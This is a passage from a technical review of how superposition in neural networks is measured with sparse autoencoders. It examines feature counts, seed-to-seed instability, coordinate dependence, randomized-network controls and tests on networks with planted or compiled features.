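Bereska and colleagues found a case where the feature count did level off as the dictionary grew. They compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length keeps growing as the ruler gets shorter. To test whether SAE feature counts also keep growing, they trained a network with 64 neurons on three parity tasks. Each task is to determine whether an odd or even number of its four bits are ones, which limits the amount of useful information. They then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents and various values of the penalty $\lambda$.

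The number of effective features $F$, an entropy-based count, levelled off as the dictionary widened when the penalty weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 or above. At $\lambda = 0.01$, $F$ was still rising at the widest dictionary, and at $\lambda = 10$ the penalty suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues interpret the plateau as a property of the network and the continued growth as feature splitting.

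The activations came from the same kind of network in each case, so the penalty at least determines whether a plateau appears. It would be circular to call 0.1 an appropriate penalty because it produces a plateau, and then use that plateau to estimate the number of features. The plateau would be better evidence about the network if its height stayed the same over a wide range of penalties and matched a number of features known in advance. In Conjecture's report, SAEs with the correct dictionary size recovered planted features well across about a tenfold range of penalties. A stable result can therefore reflect real structure, but the parity experiment had no known number of features to compare it with.

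The threshold of 0.1 also doesn't carry over to other layers. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100 but the penalty by only 10, so a $\lambda$ of 0.1 then has the same effect as 0.01 had before, at which the count kept growing. The same $\lambda$ could therefore give a plateau in one layer and splitting in another just because their activations differ in size.

The number of live latents can also keep growing after $F$ plateaus, since rare latents add little to $F$. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, 21,000 latents were live but $F$ was only 5,600. This makes 41 live latents and 11 effective features per dimension.

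### The error that remains

An SAE's reconstruction error may come from features that its dictionary lacks. In Leask and colleagues' experiment, the narrower SAE had an error of 3.29 on inputs containing "make sure" and 2.70 on other inputs. The wider SAE, which had a latent for the phrase, had errors of 2.52 and 2.23 respectively. The gap between the two kinds of input was about half as large in the wider SAE.

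Their table also gives no evidence that the widest dictionary was complete. Doubling the width from 49,152 to 98,304 latents still reduced the error by 6%, though the first doubling had reduced it by 18%. Anthropic's SAEs showed a similar trend when measured by the language model's predictions. Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction from 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to performance, compared with 94.5% for 131,072 latents and a different penalty.

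Some of the remaining error has causes other than missing features. The sparsity penalty shrinks every active latent's value by $\lambda/2$, so even a perfect dictionary of orthogonal directions leaves a squared error of $\lambda^2/4$ per active latent. Noise in the activations also adds error. More broadly, Michaud and colleagues suggest that SAEs miss structure either because there are an enormous number of very rare features or because SAEs are built on incorrect assumptions about how networks represent features. A wider dictionary would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

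Converting the error into a number of missing features also requires knowing how common those features are. Under Michaud and colleagues' model with on/off features, the loss from the features still missing falls as $K^{-\alpha}$, where $K$ is the number of latents. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, halving that loss takes four times as many latents. If the power law continues indefinitely, the list of features never ends.

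### Telling real latents from artefacts

Researchers could improve the count by removing latents that do not correspond to anything the network has learned. Latents can be interpretable even when the network is untrained, so interpretability is not enough to identify which ones to keep. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs had similar interpretability scores and reconstruction measures on random and trained transformers. This can happen because the text itself has structure, some of which remains after random weights process it.

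Anthropic had run a similar comparison by shuffling the weights of its one-layer model. The resulting dictionary had many latents for single words, such as "file" and "nature". The researchers could make little sense of most of the others, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone. The two findings are compatible, because a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe and can raise an average score even if the network has learned nothing. A count of interpretable latents therefore needs to be compared with one from a randomized network. An SAE can also score well on common evaluations while splitting one feature into several latents, as Shi and colleagues note.

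Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical method called knockoffs. It creates a synthetic copy of each latent that has the same correlations with the other latents, but no additional information about a chosen label. A classifier then receives both the latents and their copies. Each latent's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight:

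$$\text{score}_j = |\text{weight of latent } j| - |\text{weight of its copy}|$$

A useless latent is as likely to have a negative score as a positive one. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false discoveries. The method sets its cut-off to keep the expected share of false discoveries below a chosen limit.

Enkhbayar used this to find latents in Pythia-70M that carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. From a dictionary of 32,768 latents, he took the 512 most active on 4,096 sentences. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the method selected 129. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but the test does not support this, because a latent for French text could correspond perfectly to a feature of the network and still carry no information about the sentiment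 of an English review.

The test could also miss useful latents, since it limits false discoveries but not omissions. Its guarantee depends on a model of how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar approximates them with a normal distribution, although SAE latents are usually zero on most inputs. The 512 most active latents are less than 2% of the dictionary and not a random sample, so the result cannot be used to estimate how many of the 32,768 are real.

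Removing a latent and measuring the effect on the network's predictions gives more relevant evidence. Anthropic found that removing the latent for Arabic script makes Arabic text less likely. Training an SAE uses only the activations, so this effect indicates that the latent reflects something the network uses, which helps to exclude artefacts. The test doesn't exclude composition, because removing a latent for "blue square" could also have a sensible effect when the network represents only "blue" and "square".

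### When the count is a bound

The number of live latents is a lower bound on the number of features if every latent corresponds to a different feature, because the dictionary may miss some features. It is an upper bound if every feature has at least one latent to itself, because splitting, composition and artefacts can only add latents. The pentagon, which has five features and a true value of 2.5 features per dimension, illustrates these possibilities.

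| Dictionary | Live latents | Estimate per dimension | Type of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four features, one latent each | 4 | 2 | lower |
| Five features, one latent each | 5 | 2.5 | both, so exact |
| Five features and all five adjacent pairs | 10 | 5 | upper |
| Four features and three adjacent pairs | 7 | 3.5 | neither |
| Two adjacent features and their pair | 3 | 1.5 | neither |

The last two dictionaries both miss features and contain compositions, but one gives too high an estimate and the other too low. SAEs for language models probably also miss features and contain compositions. The 12 million live latents for Claude can't be treated as an upper bound on the number of features because of the missing London boroughs. They aren't a reliable lower bound either, because of splitting and composition.

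A lower bound is easier to establish than an upper bound. Researchers could count only latents that respond to distinct properties, affect the network's predictions when removed, and cannot be replaced by combinations of other latents. If more than $m$ latents passed all three tests, that would be good evidence of superposition, even if the dictionary missed many other features. An upper bound requires evidence that no feature is missing, and no dictionary for a language model has come close to providing it.

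## How the measures depend on the choice of features and coordinates

Measures of superposition depend on the list of features used. Each method of finding features produces a different list, and no dictionary has yet provided a complete one for a layer. Even with a complete list, most measures would still depend on the coordinates used for the activation vectors, because changing the coordinates can alter the angles between feature directions without altering the network's output.

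### Maps that leave the network's function unchanged

If the next layer multiplies the activation vector $h$ by a weight matrix $B$, we can replace $h$ with $Ah$, for any invertible $m \times m$ matrix $A$, and replace $B$ with $BA^{-1}$. The two changes cancel:

$$(BA^{-1})(Ah) = Bh$$

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls this a gauge freedom, a term from physics. The feature directions become the columns of $AW$, so the Gram matrix changes from $W^{\top}W$ to $W^{\top}A^{\top}AW$. If $A$ is a rotation, $A^{\top}A$ is the identity matrix, so the Gram matrix and the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix stay the same. Rotations therefore leave overlaps, feature dimensionality and spectral counts unchanged, but invertible maps in general can change them.

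For example, take three feature directions of length one in a three-dimensional layer, each 60 degrees from the other two:

$$w_1 = 0.707\,(1, 1, 0), \quad w_2 = 0.707\,(1, 0, 1), \quad w_3 = 0.707\,(0, 1, 1)$$

The directions are linearly independent, and every pair has an overlap of 1/2. The matrix

$$A = 0.707 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends them to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are exactly orthogonal. Before the map, a neuron in the next layer could read the first feature with the weights 0.707 (1, 1, −1). After it, the neuron needs the weights (1, 0, 0), and it receives the same value $f_1$ as before. The table shows what happens to the measures if the features are independent and have equal variance.

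| Measure | Before the map | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 1 | 1 |
| $R^2$ of the best linear decoder | 1 | 1 |
| Feature dimensionality, $D_i$ | 0.67 | 1 |
| Coherence | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean squared overlap | 0.25 | 0 |
| Participation ratio of the activations | 2 | 3 |
| Effective rank of $W$ | 2.83 | 3 |
| Superposition Index | 1.06 | 1 |
| Packing degree | 1 | 0 |

An invertible map does not change the number of features, because it cannot merge two directions or shrink one to zero. For the same reason, it cannot make the pentagon's five directions orthogonal. It can still change how crowded they are by this measure. Stretching the plane threefold along $w_1$ lowers the total feature dimensionality from 2 to 1.27, and the values for individual features, which were all 0.40, now range from 0.14 to 0.40.

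An invertible linear map of the coordinates does not change recovery scores if the decoder's weights are free, because the decoder can first undo the map. These scores include the superposition benefit and the alternative capacity $\ell_i$ that Scherlis and colleagues proposed. The packing degree can change, because it counts only features that overlap. It was 1 in the earlier example, which had an antipodal pair along the $x$-axis of a plane and a third feature along the $y$-axis. The map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x + y, y)$ tilts the third direction towards the $x$-axis, which raises the packing degree to 1.5, although no feature becomes easier to recover.

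The map also leaves some interference weights unchanged. The token-to-token weights that Turner and colleagues studied are entries of $V^{\top}W$, where the change in $V$ exactly offsets the change in $W$. The entries of the Gram matrix can change, because nothing in them offsets the change in $W$.

We can carry a trained SAE over to the new coordinates by applying $A$ to its dictionary and $A^{-1}$ before its encoder. Its latents keep the same values, so the number of live latents doesn't change. But training a new SAE on the transformed activations may not produce this same SAE, because squared error now penalizes mistakes in some directions more than before. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar change by gradually moving from ordinary squared error to a training error that gives low-variance directions more weight. The SAEs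 learned fewer latents that depended on the random seed, but they reconstructed the original activations much worse.

Cain measured how far the angles between activation vectors can move in small trained image classifiers by inserting a matrix after a hidden layer and multiplying the final weights by its inverse. On handwritten digits, the predictions were identical, but the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors changed by 0.13 on average. The ten nearest neighbours of each vector before and after the change had an average overlap of 0.72. Cain describes this as 28% of neighbours changing, but the overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the size of the union of the two sets, so only about 16% changed. The experiment did not measure angles between feature directions. It shows that the network's function does not determine the angles between activation vectors, but because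 Cain chose the matrices, it does not show that training picks those angles arbitrarily.

Cain suggests reporting geometry in a standard coordinate system, such as whitened coordinates, in which the activations have equal variance in every direction. Whitening would make the participation ratio exactly $m$ for any layer that uses all its dimensions, so the ratio could no longer distinguish between such layers. It would make $D_i$ equal to $\ell_i$ when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and it would also make $D_i$ depend on how common the features are. In the pentagon where one feature has ten times the variance of each of the others, whitening lowers the total dimensionality from 2 to 1.66.

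### When the architecture fixes the coordinates

The cancellation needs a purely linear step between the two matrices. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the only invertible matrices that commute with it are those that reorder the neurons or multiply them by positive numbers. A ReLU layer therefore has fixed axes, but no fixed scale along them. Take two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which overlap by 0.71. If we triple the second neuron's incoming weights and bias and divide its outgoing weights by three, the network computes the same function, but the second direction becomes (0.71, 2.12). After both directions are rescaled to length one, their overlap is only 0.32.

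Cain leaves open what normalization layers do, but in Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia they make overlap in the residual stream better defined than the general argument suggests. Llama models divide the residual-stream vector by a quantity proportional to its length before each layer reads it. A rotation preserves every length, so later weights can undo it. A map that stretches some vectors more than others changes the divisor by a factor that varies between inputs, which fixed weights can't undo. This leaves only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, all of which preserve the size of the angles between feature directions. GPT-2 and Pythia also subtract the mean of the vector's entries from each entry, which restricts the rotations further.

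Other parts of a transformer allow any invertible change of coordinates. An attention head multiplies the residual stream by one matrix to get its value vectors, takes a weighted average of them over positions, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. These steps are linear in the value vectors, so combining the first matrix with any invertible map and the second with its inverse leaves the head's output unchanged. Two transformers with the same architecture and identical outputs can therefore have very different angles between the features in their value vectors.

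### Four lists for one layer

Researchers have taken features from named concepts that a probe can detect, averages over classes of inputs, the vocabulary, and SAE latents. These choices give very different numbers of features per dimension for GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Probes for French and for dogs would detect at most two features, or 0.003 per dimension. Treating each of the 50,257 vocabulary tokens as a feature, as Liu and colleagues do for language models, gives 65 per dimension. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs have 21 latents per dimension, and Leask and colleagues' widest SAE has 128.

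The scores of individual features also depend on the list. Each of the pentagon's features has $D_i = 0.40$. If a researcher had found only $w_1$ and $w_2$, the formula would give each of them 0.91, and if only $w_1$ and $w_3$, 0.60. Adding a feature to the list cannot raise the $D_i$ of one already there, because it only adds a squared projection to the denominator. So if the directions are right, the $D_i$ computed from an incomplete list is an upper bound on the $D_i$ from the complete list.

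The estimated feature directions may be wrong, since probes and averages estimate different things even for the same feature. In the earlier example with three directions 60 degrees apart, if the features are independent and either on or off, the average activation vector when feature 1 is on, minus the average when it is off, is $w_1$. A linear probe that reads feature 1 without interference has weights proportional to (1, 1, −1), which point in a different direction from $w_1$. The directions from averages overlap by 0.5, whereas those from probes overlap by −0.33. As a result, $D_i$ is 0.67 when computed from the averages and 0.82 when computed from the probes.

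### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

If the features are SAE latents, the list of features changes even when the researcher repeats the same procedure, because training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in these initial weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They then matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the dictionary directions. They called a latent shared if both matchings paired it with the same latent and both similarities were at least 0.7.

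SAEs trained from different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. When nine seeds were compared, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. The shared fraction was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B. This fraction fell when the SAEs had more latents or more of them were active at once, and rose with longer training. Many latents without a counterpart had good descriptions, so a single SAE probably misses features that another would find.

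Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely report agreement between seeds, which they measure as the average absolute cosine similarity after the best one-to-one pairing. Their TopK SAEs, with 16,384 latents on another layer of Pythia-160M, reached 0.80 with training settings chosen to maximize agreement. A score of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of latents are shared. Random directions would also score above zero, since each of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions has a neighbour with a similarity of about 0.15. Agreement averaged 0.96 for the most common latents but 0.51 for those active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens in a million.

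Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, which let them estimate how often each latent reappears in other SAEs. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a latent whose similarity to it was 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did.

| Study | SAEs | Criterion | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | TopK, 32,768 latents, Pythia-160M | shared by two seeds | 42% |
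| Paulo and Belrose | 131,000 latents, Llama 3 8B | shared by two seeds | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | TopK, 16,384 latents, Pythia-160M | average similarity of pairs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | TopK, 16,384 latents, GPT-2 | stable across 96 seeds | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | ReLU with a sparsity penalty, 16,384 latents, GPT-2 | stable across seeds | 81% |

Studies disagree about which kind of SAE is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty than between TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues found the reverse, and point out that their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average consistency. On GPT-2, the ReLU SAEs were more stable but had worse reconstruction.

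The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference but shared only 2% of its latents with it. With 50 million tokens, it shared 29%.

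A count of latents does not reveal disagreement between seeds, because the researcher sets the dictionary width. Paulo and Belrose's first two dictionaries each have 43 latents per dimension. They share 18 per dimension, and merging them gives 67 distinct latents per dimension. Across their nine dictionaries, over 100,000 latents, or about 134 per dimension, appear in only one dictionary.

### When the data determine the directions

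Counting only the latents that reappear across SAE seeds can omit real features. Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with eight features active at a time. They gave 80 features random directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each seed led to a different set of directions within the plane. Keeping only the stable latents would give 2.5 features per dimension instead of 3.1 and would leave out the most crowded features in the layer.

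Something similar may happen in GPT-2. The unstable latents changed from seed to seed but spanned much the same subspace. They were also active less often than stable latents, and removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Gerasimov and colleagues say these results support their explanation but don't prove that it accounts for every unstable latent.

Song and colleagues describe a condition under which sparse data determine the directions: no two different combinations of at most $k$ directions may produce the same activation vector. If coefficients can have either sign, this requires at least $2k$ dimensions. The pentagon meets the condition if only one feature is active at a time, but not if two can be. If two dictionaries meet the condition and both rebuild a suitable set of activation vectors exactly, using $k$ entries for each vector, a classical theorem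 guarantees that the dictionaries are the same up to order and scale. This guarantee still holds when the activation vectors and directions are all multiplied by the same invertible matrix, so sparsity can identify the list of features in any coordinates, although the angles between them still depend on the coordinates.

The guarantee is far from covering real SAEs, which never reconstruct activations exactly. It also requires a set of $k\binom{K}{k}^2$ activation vectors, which is about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ for 16,384 latents even if only two are active at a time. That many vectors are sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may succeed with much less data. But more data alone does not ensure that SAEs agree. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it converge to the same dictionary under several conditions, including that the best dictionary is unique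 up to order and that training finds it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to training failing to find the best dictionary, since an SAE's loss has many local minima.

SAEs trained with different seeds can also disagree because their dictionaries are too wide. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents to recover 80 planted features, the latents matched the features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched the latents of an SAE trained with another seed with an average similarity of only 0.77. The SAEs had found the features but differed in their spare latents.

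### Directions that training barely changed

SAEs that hardly learn their directions raise stronger doubts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they fixed every dictionary direction at its random starting value and trained only the encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

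The soft-frozen SAEs scored close to ordinary ones. With 160 latents active, language-model descriptions of their latents predicted activity with 88% accuracy, against 90% for ordinary SAEs. The soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of editing one fact without disturbing others, against 0.72, and explained 79% of the variance in the activations, against 85%. The strictly frozen dictionary did well when researchers used its best single latent to detect a concept, but it explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing.

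A similarity limit of 0.8 still lets a direction change substantially. A direction at this limit can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, while two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Soft-frozen SAEs could therefore have learned a good deal about the network, so their high scores do not show that random directions are good enough. The strictly frozen results are cleaner evidence, and they show that reconstruction and editing distinguish learned directions from random ones.

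The number of live latents is almost no evidence that a dictionary's directions belong to the network. In the strictly frozen dictionary, whose directions are chosen at random, only 0.5% of latents were dead, compared with 0.1% in ordinary SAEs. That leaves 31.8 live latents per dimension for the random directions and 32.0 for the learned ones. Overlap statistics from a strictly frozen dictionary would describe only its random starting values.

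If trained directions stay near their starting points, comparisons between SAEs with the same seed are also suspect. Suppose one latent from each of two such SAEs keeps a similarity of 0.8 with their shared starting direction, and the two latents otherwise move independently. They then have a similarity of 0.64 even if the SAEs have learned nothing in common. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Google DeepMind's original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may explain why other researchers found matching latents in adjacent layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) likewise attributes the stability of archetypal SAEs, which are designed to make dictionaries more reproducible, to their shared starting values.

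### Superposition in networks that have learned nothing

A dictionary could also describe an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a later version of the paper on randomly initialized transformers mentioned earlier, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models in which they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As in the earlier version, description scores for the randomized models were often close to those for the trained models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that destroyed the structure of the text by giving each occurrence of a token a new random vector.

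Most latents in random networks responded to one or a few tokens, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. This difference was visible in the spread of activity over tokens but not in the description scores.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may inherit superposition from their inputs. If an input is a sparse sum of overlapping directions, multiplying it by a random matrix produces another such sum with the same feature values. When the matrix is square and invertible, it preserves the number of features but changes the angles between them. Their toy experiments suggest that random ReLU layers may also increase apparent sparsity, but the researchers could not determine which effect explains the transformer results.

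A random network may therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, so a high count in a trained network does not show that training produced the superposition. When comparing a trained network with a randomized one, it is useful to measure seed stability as well. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, some latents still had high description scores, but the stable fraction fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable.

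### Scores relative to a stated list

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a universal list of what the model uses. The measures can still be defended, because Shi and colleagues define superposition for a chosen set of features, and a score can be objective once that set is fixed. The vocabulary is the clearest example. It is public and doesn't change between seeds, so two researchers who measure overlaps between a model's token directions will get the same answer. A list of named concepts would likewise let researchers follow the same features through training.

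The existence of superposition, and not only its amount, depends on the list of features, even if we require that a decoder can recover more than $m$ features from the layer. For example, ten independent on/off features with orthogonal directions in ten dimensions can occur in 1,023 different nonempty combinations, and we could treat each combination as a feature whose direction is the sum of its parts. Exactly one of these new features is active on any input that isn't empty, the additive model holds, and a ReLU decoder can recover all 1,023 without error. The same activations therefore have one feature per dimension and no overlap on the first list, and about 102 per dimension with a great deal of overlap on the second.

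As with composition in SAEs, a sparsity penalty can favour the longer list. A researcher needs another reason to prefer the shorter list, such as later layers responding to its ten features separately. Anyone who reports superposition relative to a list should therefore explain why its features count as separate.

For a score to be usable, researchers should also report how they obtained each direction, since probe weights and class averages differ, and which coordinates they used, including any rescaling or whitening. If the score comes from an SAE, they should report the kind of SAE, the dictionary width, the number of active latents and the amount of training data, along with results from several independent seeds and from a network with randomized weights.

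Researchers need to define agreement between seeds separately. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, with 5 million training tokens, matching latents by encoder direction and by dictionary direction gave the same counterpart for 67% of latents, but only 2% also had similarities above 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as alive only if its own encoder and dictionary directions have a similarity above 0.1. Researchers who calculate agreement over live latents alone should report how many latents they removed, because removing those without a counterpart raises the percentage without making the dictionaries more alike.

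## Tests on networks whose true features are known

SAEs trained from different seeds can agree and still be wrong. To check whether a measure of superposition is correct, researchers need a network whose features they already know.

A good measure should give the right number (calibration), put layers in the right order (correlation), and show no superposition where there is none (no false alarms). A measure can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, a measure that always returned twice the true number of features per dimension would correlate perfectly with the truth. But it would give 5 instead of 2.5 for the pentagon, and 2 instead of 1 for two orthogonal features in a plane. The score of 2 would be a false alarm, because orthogonal features are not in superposition.

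Researchers know the true features when they have planted them in synthetic data, trained a toy network on them, or compiled a program into a network's weights. Each setup resembles a trained language model in some ways but not others.

| Known features | Like a language model | Unlike a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Directions planted in synthetic data | Can have thousands of features, with unequal frequencies and correlations | No network chose the directions, and the additive model holds exactly |
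| Features given to a toy network | Training chooses the directions | Usually few, independent features and one simple task |
| Variables of a compiled program | Transformer architecture, with several steps of computation | No training on text, and only a handful of input symbols |

### The toy-model test of the entropy score

Bereska and colleagues tested their superposition score $\psi$ on 100 toy networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced. The score is the entropy-based number of effective features $F$ divided by the width. Each network compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. Sparsity ranged from 0.1% to 99.9%. For each trained network, they collected 10,000 activation vectors, trained an SAE with 40 latents and a penalty weight of 0.1, and calculated $\psi$ from the latents' activity.

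The reference values for comparison came from the toy networks' own weights. The entropy formula and the squared-length count, $\lVert W \rVert_F^2/m$, each had a correlation of 0.99 with the reference values when applied directly to those weights. When calculated from the SAE's activity, $\psi$ had a correlation of 0.94. The squared-length count failed when applied to the SAE's weights, giving values from 0.1 to 0.7 where the expected range was 1 to 4.

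The strength of this evidence depends on how the reference values were calculated, and Bereska and colleagues give no formula for them. They say only that the Gram matrix of the toy weights reveals the amount of compression. If the reference values come from the entropy formula itself, the 0.94 shows that the formula gives consistent answers with and without an SAE, not that those answers are accurate. The choice of formula may matter little here, because most directions in these toy networks have a length near 0 or near 1, so the entropy formula and the squared lengths both come close to counting the represented features.

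The scores can also be inaccurate despite a correlation of 0.94. If the reference values are evenly spread between 1 and 4, the typical error is about 0.3 features per dimension after the best linear rescaling of the scores, and it could be much larger without rescaling. A single correlation doesn't show how the score behaves on the dense networks, which should represent five features in five neurons and score 1.

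The test was also easy for an entropy measure. Within each network, all 20 features were equally common and had the same range of values, so the represented ones should have had similar shares of the activity. Entropy is inaccurate when the shares are unequal, as in the pentagon with one dominant feature, which scores 0.80 instead of 2.5. Only sparsity varied across the 100 networks, so anything that rises steadily with sparsity would correlate with the reference values to some extent, even if it didn't measure superposition. A stricter test would keep sparsity fixed and change the number of features.

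The sparsity penalty's effect on the weights seems too small to explain why the squared-length count fails on SAE weights, although Bereska and colleagues attribute the failure to it. For a single feature with values between 0 and 1, a penalty weight of 0.1 shortens the best latent direction only to a length of about 0.98. Five such latents would give a score of 0.96, and an SAE that found more features would score higher. The scores of 0.1 to 0.7 therefore suggest that the SAEs reconstructed the activations badly, or that the calculation divided by something other than the number of neurons, which is five.

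Bereska and colleagues also varied the settings. The correlation held across most penalty weights from 0.001 to 10, toy models with 8 to 32 features, and dictionaries 2 to 32 times as wide as the layer. It fell when the penalty was strong enough to suppress features, when the dictionary was too narrow to hold them, and when it was wide enough to split them. They attribute these failures to the toy models or the SAEs, not to the measure. That distinction helps little with a language model, because the measurement depends on the SAE and nobody has reference values that would reveal a bad setting.

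### Programs compiled into weights

The tool Tracr converts a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Bereska and colleagues used it to build one transformer that reverses sequences and another that sorts them, both for sequences of at most five symbols, drawn from a set of five. They then compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions with a learned matrix, and expanded it again with the transpose of that matrix and a ReLU, as in the toy model. They did this to create a series of networks with increasing superposition and test whether $\psi$ tracked the increase.

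Removing dimensions from the compiled models did not produce superposition. The reversal model had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, so $\psi$ started near 0.3 and rose towards 1 as dimensions were removed. Below 12 dimensions, $F$ fell along with the width, and the model's accuracy declined and then collapsed. The sorting model followed the same pattern, with about 10 effective features. Transformers trained from scratch on reversal and sorting also had about 12 and 10 effective features, respectively.

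Bereska and colleagues read this as indirect evidence that the measure detects a real limit on capacity. The best support for their reading is that accuracy, which does not depend on the SAE, began to collapse at about the width where, judging by $F$, the network had no spare capacity.

But $F$ would also track the width if the measure could not detect superposition. A participation ratio, for example, would fall as the layer shrank, however many features the layer held. No network in this experiment had a known amount of superposition above zero, so the experiment can test for false positives, but not whether the measure detects superposition or is calibrated.

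Nothing confirms that 12 is the right number, either. Tracr normally gives each possible value of a program's variables its own dimension, which would suggest a count closer to 45. Bereska and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy in the compiled model. That is plausible, but to test against known features, researchers should predict the 12 from the program before training an SAE.

Their explanation for the missing superposition, that sequence tasks lack sparse features, is also doubtful. If the five symbols are equally common, each is absent from 80% of positions, and at that sparsity Elhage and colleagues' toy network stored four features in two dimensions. Only one symbol can occupy a position, which makes it even easier for features to share dimensions, because a ReLU decoder recovers all five features of the pentagon without error when no two are on together. The compression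 method may be part of the reason superposition was missing. Its training objective weighted matching the original activations 100 times as heavily as matching the original outputs, so it discouraged interference even where the answer would still have been correct.

A network trained on a known task may not perform it in the expected way. One toy network seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, and its loss was lower than it could have reached by computing just 50 of them. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the advantage to a flaw in the set-up: a noisy residual stream mixed the inputs and so changed the target outputs. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. A researcher who tested a measure of superposition on this network, assuming the right answer was 2 features per neuron, would have rejected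 a correct measure.

### A large set of planted features

Measures that rely on an SAE need it to recover the features, and SynthSAEBench tests this at a more realistic scale. To generate one activation vector for its standard dataset of 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso

- draw a random number for each feature, with correlations between features, and switch on every feature whose number exceeds its threshold
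- give each active feature a positive value, typically between 4 and 5
- switch off any feature whose parent is off, and keep at most one child of each parent
- add up the directions of the remaining features, scaled by their values, plus a constant vector

The thresholds make a few features common and most rare. The parents and children form 128 trees that contain 10,880 of the features. The trees imitate the way "golden retriever" implies "dog", which implies "animal". A child's value rises and falls with its parent's. The activation vectors have the same average length as those in one layer of Pythia-160M, though this does not make the features themselves realistic.

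Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents for this dataset because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than there are true features. They measure recovery in two ways. The first pairs latents with planted features one-to-one and averages the absolute cosine similarity of their directions. The second treats each latent as a detector for the feature its direction matches best and computes an F1 score, which is high only if the latent is active on most inputs that contain the feature and on few that do not.

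The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, with an F1 of about 0.88. Their training requires the first few latents to reconstruct the activations by themselves before later latents add detail. Logistic regression probes, which learn from labelled examples, had an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so superposition had not destroyed the information about these features. The SAEs failed to extract some of it, even though the data satisfied the additive model by construction.

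Directions were less accurate. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the same dataset, and the average similarity between their latents and the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. If every latent had a similarity of 0.79 to its feature and the errors were independent, two features with an overlap of 0.5 would appear to have an overlap of only 0.31, because each latent's error multiplies the overlap by 0.79. In practice, SAEs often mix correlated features, which can raise the apparent overlap instead.

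One recovery score can also improve while the other gets worse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature values more variable, every SAE learned more accurate directions, but its F1 fell because weak activations became hard to tell from interference. Overlap statistics depend on accurate directions and entropy scores on accurate activities, so an SAE could be suitable for one but not the other.

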